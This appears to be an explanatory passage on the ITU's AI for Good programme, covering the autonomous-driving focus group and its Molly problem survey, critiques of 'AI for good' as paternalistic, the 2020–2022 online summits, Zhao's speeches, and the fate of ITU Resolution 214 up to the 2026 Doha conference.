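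The trade press called the project a "driving test" for machines, as in The Robot Report's *ITU to devise ‘driving test’ for autonomous vehicles* (2019). A human driver usually takes the test once, but the group wanted to keep monitoring how the software behaved on the road. *Path Planning FG-AI4AD's activities in the global standards, regulation & policy landscape* (Balcombe, 2020) lists international agreement on a universal minimum level of performance as one of the group's key objectives.

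To find out what the public expected, the group posed what it called the Molly problem. A girl named Molly is crossing the road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and there are no witnesses. The group asked what should happen next. Unlike the familiar puzzles about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, the Molly problem is about what the car should be able to report afterwards, which engineers and regulators can do something about.

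In the survey results Balcombe (2021) presented, 99 percent of respondents expected the car to recall the time of the collision. Ninety-six percent expected it to recall whether it had detected Molly, 91 percent whether it had detected her as a human, and 93 percent when it had identified the risk. Anyone online could take the survey, so respondents were probably interested in the subject. Still, a better sample would be unlikely to overturn majorities this large.

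The group closed on 29 September 2022 after producing three reports, according to ITU's *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving*. One specifies a protocol for safety data, another covers the ethics and law of continual monitoring, and the third describes practical demonstrations. ITU passed them to one of its study groups and presented results to the UN working party on automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed protocol included a standard set of names for the data that could be used to monitor such vehicles. This gives regulators a useful start on what a car should record, but the original "driving test" concerned the harder question of how well a car must drive. The reports' titles do not suggest that the group settled that question.

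The group justified its work by citing the 1.3 million people who die on the roads each year. Vehicles with human drivers cause nearly all of those deaths, and a data protocol for self-driving cars will not prevent them soon.

### Who decides what is good

By the end of 2019 critics were attacking the whole idea of "AI for good". VentureBeat's *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) argued that poverty and the distribution of resources are political problems, often the result of failed institutions, and that technology diverts attention from their causes. It recalled similar promises from the past, such as that telecentres would transform education in developing countries, and asked whether anyone wanted big technology companies to "solve" such problems.

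Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University who studies technology in poorer countries, makes the charge of paternalism directly. Arora (2024), in *How ‘AI for Good’ is Bad for Product Design*, compares today's projects to colonial officials' imposition of English on India, supposedly for its own good. She writes that companies seeking their next billion customers describe their business in poorer countries as altruism. She also objects on practical grounds, citing a test by Meta researchers in which commercial image-recognition systems were 15 to 20 percent better at identifying household objects from the United States than objects from poor homes in Burkina Faso and Somalia. The systems' standard image of soap was a bottle of liquid, although many homes use bar soap.

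Arora criticizes technology philanthropy in general, but parts of the criticism fit the 2019 summit well. The supporters of AI Commons were mostly institutions in rich countries, and a company that sells AI gave a main keynote. *Funding AI for Good* (2025) examines funders' agendas instead of blaming project teams. It draws on earlier research which found that such projects need a thorough understanding of the problem as well as suitable technology, and the summit had far more of the technology to offer.

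The closest the organisers came to a reply was Werner's article of 2020. He acknowledged that societies have different priorities and different ideas of what is "good", and asked how anyone could then know which challenges to work on. "That is easy", he answered, because the UN has the SDGs. He is partly right, because the governments of poor countries agreed to those goals along with everybody else, and nobody in Geneva invented them. But a ministry cannot work out from a goal such as ending hunger whether to spend its money on satellite images, fertiliser or roads, and the critics want poorer countries to make that decision for themselves.

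Control over what speakers say has remained contentious since Zhao left. *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the organisers approached the AI researcher Abeba Birhane about her talk, hours before she was due to give a keynote. Birhane wrote that they had pressed her to curb her criticism of powerful corporations. The ITU responded that speakers were welcome to share their personal views, and did not deny asking for cuts.

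There is a good argument against the charge of paternalism, although the organisers did not make it. At the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference, African and Arab governments had wanted the ITU to do more on AI, and rich countries had held it back. It would be odd to say the agency imposed its help on states that had asked for it. In D+C's *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, Arora also urges people in poorer countries to use AI for their own ends. The charge therefore has more force against how the summit chose its projects than against the ITU's involvement in AI. The organisers could have answered much of it by asking ministries and aid agencies what problems they had before inviting sponsors and AI specialists.

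## 2020 to 2022: the summit as a year-round online programme

The ITU had planned the fourth summit for 4 to 8 May 2020, at a conference centre in Geneva. On 10 March it postponed the meeting to late September because of COVID-19. The circular to members, ITU's *New dates of AI for Good Global Summit* (2020), kept the same conference centre, but a public notice gave the venue as ITU headquarters. The organisers soon moved that year's whole event online, so neither venue was used. Zhao described the new arrangement as "all year, always online".

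The online programme began on 27 March with the first of a series of free weekly webinars. *ICT×COVID-19との闘い* (Kaneko, 2020; cited earlier as 金子) describes them as Zoom panel discussions lasting about an hour and a half. They dealt mainly with COVID-19 until the end of April, then returned to the summit's usual range of subjects. Sessions on gender, food and the environment took place on 5, 7 and 8 May, the week originally planned for the summit in Geneva.

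Microsoft had been the only platinum sponsor in 2019 but was now one of several "supporters". The Swiss government was the strategic sponsor.

### The first webinar: South Korea

The opening webinar was about how South Korea had contained COVID-19 without shutting down its economy. Seon Kui Lee of the national disease control agency and Tai-Myoung Chung, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, described the main measures:

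- **Testing.** The company Seegene used AI to develop a test kit in under three weeks, when two or three months would have been normal. Regulators approved it within a week. By late March the country had 118 testing stations and was running about 15,000 tests a day.
- **Border checks.** Ministries, airlines and phone companies supplied information about travellers, who then reported their health through an app for 14 days.
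- **Contact tracing.** Officials interviewed infected people and checked their accounts against phone locations, card payments and security cameras.
- **Sorting patients.** Doctors divided patients into four levels of severity. One company's software could examine a chest X-ray in three seconds.

Chung said that nobody could have developed a test so quickly without AI. That may be true, but AI played a small part in the rest of South Korea's response. Kaneko lists the lessons the country took from its failure to contain MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015: respond fast, test as much as possible, follow up contacts thoroughly and work with private companies. A government doesn't need AI to act on these lessons, but it would be hard to do so without laboratories, testing stations and a legal power to collect phone records. A poor country could therefore copy the software and still lack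 most of the system.

The tracing also compromised privacy. According to Kaneko, a government website withheld infected people's names but published their age, sex, workplace, approximate address, the shops they had visited and the trains they had taken. Colleagues or neighbours could often have identified them. Volunteers used the data to build an app that sounded an alarm within 100 metres of a place where an infected person had been. ITU News Magazine's account of the webinar presents the tracing as one of the reasons for South Korea's success and mentions no objection to it. The organisers returned to the subject a week later, in a webinar listed in the Inter-American Development Bank's *The AI for Good Webinar Series* (2020) as "Using mobile phones & AI for contact tracing while respecting privacy".

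The webinar succeeded in spreading information. Kaneko wrote the article so that Japanese companies and officials could learn from the examples, and complained that Japan had not publicised its own measures in the same way. Later panels also included sceptics. In April, Missy Cummings of Duke University told an audience interested in self-driving cars that extra sensors would not solve the cars' central problem, judgment under uncertainty. She asked how anyone could guarantee the safety of a system that did not perform the same way every time.

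### Start-ups and Breakthrough Days

The ITU launched the AI for Good Innovation Factory, a series of online pitching sessions for start-ups, in May 2020. NGI's *AI for Good Global Summit 2020* (2020), an event notice from a European internet programme, says its purpose was to connect "change-makers with problem owners". At the first session, on 15 May, five founders had four minutes each to present their companies to a team of mentors and then answered questions:

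| Start-up | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Greyparrot | Image recognition for the waste industry |
| IVOW AI | Cultural data to help companies engage consumers |
| 1DOC3 | Online access to doctors in the Spanish-speaking world |
| EQ4ALL | Access to information and education for deaf people |
| Child Growth Monitor | A phone app that measures children for malnutrition |

The mentors mostly gave business advice. Stephen Ibaraki, the summit's reputed founder, told the entrepreneurs that they needed customers who agreed that there was "something they are willing to pay for". This was a change from 2018, when mentors were supposed to favour projects that dealt with a market failure, which usually means that the people with the problem cannot pay enough to make a solution profitable. Greyparrot, which sells to waste companies, can meet Ibaraki's test more easily than Child Growth Monitor, because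 the parents of malnourished children are unlikely to be good customers and an aid agency or ministry would have to buy the service for them.

Still, the new test had one advantage over the 2018 criteria, because a paying customer has agreed to use the result. The Innovation Factory also let companies bring work they had already started, which was probably more realistic than expecting a team to invent a project during a three-day meeting.

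The Breakthrough Days ran online from 21 to 30 September 2020, starting on the day the postponed summit would have opened. Virtual Activism (2020) lists their subjects as gender, food and pandemics. Pandemics had replaced the environment, which was in the organisers' original plan for the breakthrough sessions. The stated aim was again to generate projects that would advance the SDGs.

Some problem owners were far from being able to use AI, as a story from the May session on the environment shows. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the Montreal institute Mila, had offered to help local non-profit groups develop AI systems. Most asked "what data?", and some wanted lessons in Excel or help with keeping an inventory. Luccioni concluded that researchers should start with tutorials about what data is and how it can help, and that AI might follow in five years. These groups were in a rich city with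 one of the world's best-known AI institutes. Many organisations seem to have had no data in usable form, although the plans for a data commons assumed that they had useful data and needed a reason to share it.

### Who could take part

The programme stayed online through 2021 and 2022. In February 2022 the ITU added the Neural Network, a networking site where members could watch sessions and find one another between events. It used AI to suggest contacts and content. The addition was sensible because the webinars had replaced the summit's speeches better than its chance meetings, such as one between a ministry official and an engineer.

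Two participation figures have been reported for the online years, 20,000 people and 37,000 people from more than 180 countries. Neither appears in Zhao's 2020 editorial, his two main addresses of 2022 or the member states' AI resolution of that year. The resolution gives the number of UN agencies that took part (more than 40) but not the number of people. Zhao wrote in 2020 that the new format was broadening the movement "wider than ever before", without giving a number.

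It is also unclear what the two figures count. Someone who flew to Geneva in 2019 probably attended for several days, while an online total might include everybody who registered for one webinar or opened an account and never came back. Even a total of 37,000 people would therefore not show that the programme had sixteen times the reach of the 2019 summit, which drew about 2,300 in person. The online audience was probably larger, but the figures are too uncertain to show by how much.

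Going online removed obstacles for some people, including the African experts who had missed the 2018 summit. Attending no longer required a visa, a flight or a hotel room in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. The webinars were free, and people could watch a recording if the live session fell in the middle of the night where they lived. Alexander Tsado and Nick Bradshaw, who ran African AI networks, planned to use the 2020 programme to present African start-ups, including an Ivorian company that lets farmers monitor their plantations remotely and a firm that detects insurance fraud.

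The move online mostly helped people who already had a good connection. Ninety minutes of video can use up a large part of a small monthly data allowance, and in the poorest countries even a basic plan is expensive. An engineer in Nairobi with office broadband could now take part easily, but a nurse in a clinic without reliable electricity could not, and neither could most of the farmers whom the food session was about. The change narrowed the gap between Geneva and distant capitals more than the gap between those capitals and the countryside. The number of countries represented would not show this, because a country counts as represented even if its only participant is in the capital.

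Other ITU meetings returned to Geneva sooner. In March 2022 about 1,000 delegates from 120 countries came to the agency's standardization assembly, and others joined remotely. That was probably the fairest arrangement, since people could take part whether or not they could travel.

### What Zhao said from 2020 to 2022

Zhao's public statements in these years became less concerned with the dangers of AI, and by 2022 his main speeches hardly dealt with AI at all:

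| Statement | Risks of AI he named | What he said about inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial, 2020 | None | Nothing specific |
| Foreword to a UN compendium, 2020 | Job displacement, autonomous weapons, biased algorithms | Agencies warn of a capability gap between richer and poorer countries |
| World AI Conference, July 2020 | None in the published extract | Nothing in the published extract |
| Message to the Council, March 2022 | AI not mentioned | 2.9 billion people unconnected |
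| Plenipotentiary speech, September 2022 | AI not mentioned | 2.7 billion people offline |

The foreword is the most serious of the five. It introduced a collection in which more than 30 UN bodies described their work on AI, and in it Zhao wrote that AI "must face complex questions about trust" if it was to be a force for good. He then named the three risks in the table and concluded that no nation, company or organisation could address them alone. He had said much the same in 2019, but his list then also included privacy and social manipulation. He may have left these out of the foreword only because he had less space, but privacy would have been the most topical risk on the list, because governments were using phone records that year to track infected people.

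His remarks to the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, were the most enthusiastic. China Daily's *Quotable quotes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2020) quotes him as calling AI research the driving force of social transformation and adding, "Accelerating R&D in AI is universally acknowledged." He seems to have meant that everyone accepts the need to speed up research. That was not true, since Margaret Chan and Stuart Russell had both given reasons for caution at his first summit, though neither had asked for research to stop. The extract is only a few sentences long and comes from a Chinese state newspaper that was choosing attractive quotations, so he may have mentioned risks elsewhere in the speech.

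By 2022 Zhao had other concerns. In *My message to ITU Council 2022*, Zhao (2022) wrote about the war in Ukraine, damage to the country's telecommunications and the billions of people without a connection. Opening his last Plenipotentiary Conference, in Bucharest that September, Zhao (2022) described the gaps between rich and poor countries, cities and villages, and men and women. In both texts he called equal access more than "a moral responsibility". Equal access was the ITU's oldest concern, and the agency had money, staff and a clear mandate to work on it. A telecommunications engineer at the end of his career understandably chose it over AI, but the choice also suggests that AI for Good was less central to his idea of the agency than the summits made it look.

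In the five statements, Zhao never raised the possibility, as Russell had in 2017, that people might lose control of very capable AI systems. He did not discuss the concentration of data and profits in a few companies either, although the magazine that carried his editorial quoted the chairman of Siemens on this. He also left out AI's energy use, which speakers discussed in the environment session and an ITU focus group was already studying. He must have known about these subjects, since people kept raising them at events he hosted. It is more likely that, as the head of an agency funded by governments and companies, he preferred risks on which everyone could agree to cooperate.

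### Resolution 214

The Bucharest conference adopted the ITU's first resolution on AI, Resolution 214, which gave the AI for Good programme the backing from member states that the failed attempt of 2018 had not. The full text, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), is built on two ideas. Good networks help people to use AI, and AI can make networks more efficient. The states told the Secretary-General to:

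- concentrate the agency's AI work on those two aims
- keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, for example through AI for Good and the ITU's AI Repository
- help countries share information and advice about AI, particularly developing countries
- look for chances to cooperate with other organisations
- report on the work to the Council every year and to the next Plenipotentiary Conference

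The second instruction mattered most for the summits because it let Zhao's successor cite an instruction from the states, whereas Zhao had only requests from industry to cite. The states attached no budget to it, so the programme still needed sponsors.

The resolution does not mention safety, ethics, bias, privacy, jobs or weapons. The closest it comes is a line stating that AI in telecommunications "brings both opportunities and challenges". It also does not mention regulation, either to ask the ITU for it or to forbid it, and it omits the AI Readiness Index that Arab states had wanted in 2018.

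These omissions help to explain why the resolution passed. The states avoided the 2018 dispute over regulation by telling the ITU to act "within its mandate and core competencies". Countries could interpret that mandate broadly or narrowly, depending on how large a role they wanted the agency to have. The resolution also names UNESCO, the OECD and other bodies already working on AI, which addressed the complaint that the ITU was intruding on their work.

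The other reason was that the governments that had insisted on limits in 2018 wrote the final text. It combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from Europe, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. These governments had limited the resolution's subject to AI in telecommunications, so they no longer needed a separate clause to exclude everything else.

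In their draft, CEPT's *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs and the 2030 Sustainable Development* (2022), the European governments recognised that AI raises "a wide range of social, economic and ethical issues", and added that many of them were outside the ITU's mandate. The negotiators removed that passage, and the final text does not assign the ethical questions to any other body.

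Russia had argued for a wide ITU role in 2018 and came to Bucharest isolated by its war in Ukraine. Its candidate for Secretary-General won only 25 votes against Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States. Russia's isolation may have made the AI talks easier, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The conference as a whole was still contentious. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022) reports that delegates rejected even seemingly unobjectionable new language on gender and digital inclusion. An AI resolution had to be mild to pass. The same analysis predicted modest effects, such as guidance documents and toolkits, but warned that states might later use the resolution to widen the ITU's work on AI, as had happened with the internet of things.

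The prediction was partly right. In 2025 the ITU's development conference adopted its own AI resolution, proposed by Egypt. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* (2025), it requires the development sector to provide technical help and training, especially to poorer countries. In ITU's March 2026 report to the Council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General grouped the agency's AI activities under three headings. One was "Standards and Policy", though policy is not among the tasks that the states listed in 2022.

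### The 2026 conference and the summits after Zhao

The states reopened Resolution 214 at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026, with six proposals to amend it. Rutkowski calls five modest: those from African states, Arab states, Europe, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The sixth came from the United States, which wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout and to prohibit ITU work that supported AI governance, regulation or ethics.

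The new term came from the White House. Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that President Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would use it from then on. The prohibition was essentially the clause that had made the 2018 negotiations fail, with ethics added to the list.

The outcome of the six proposals is not yet public. The conference ended on 27 November with 158 states signing its Final Acts, which contain the amended resolutions, but CircleID reports that only authorised ITU users can read the provisional version. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) describes a consensus on priorities that include AI, standards for its security and interoperability, and more technical training in developing countries. These priorities would fit either a lightly amended Resolution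 214 or an unchanged one. They make a complete American victory look unlikely, though a ban on governance work could coexist with a programme of technical standards.

Bogdan-Martin succeeded Zhao in January 2023 and brought the summit back to Geneva in person that July, while the online programme continued. She inherited the difficulty of running a platform for open debate with corporate sponsors, which became public in 2025 when Abeba Birhane complained about how her keynote was handled. Bogdan-Martin's standing with governments does not seem to have suffered. Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that she won 164 of 173 votes in Doha. The debate about rules for AI has partly moved to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 under a mandate from the General Assembly. Member states had agreed in the Assembly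 to discuss the subject, which they had kept out of Resolution 214.
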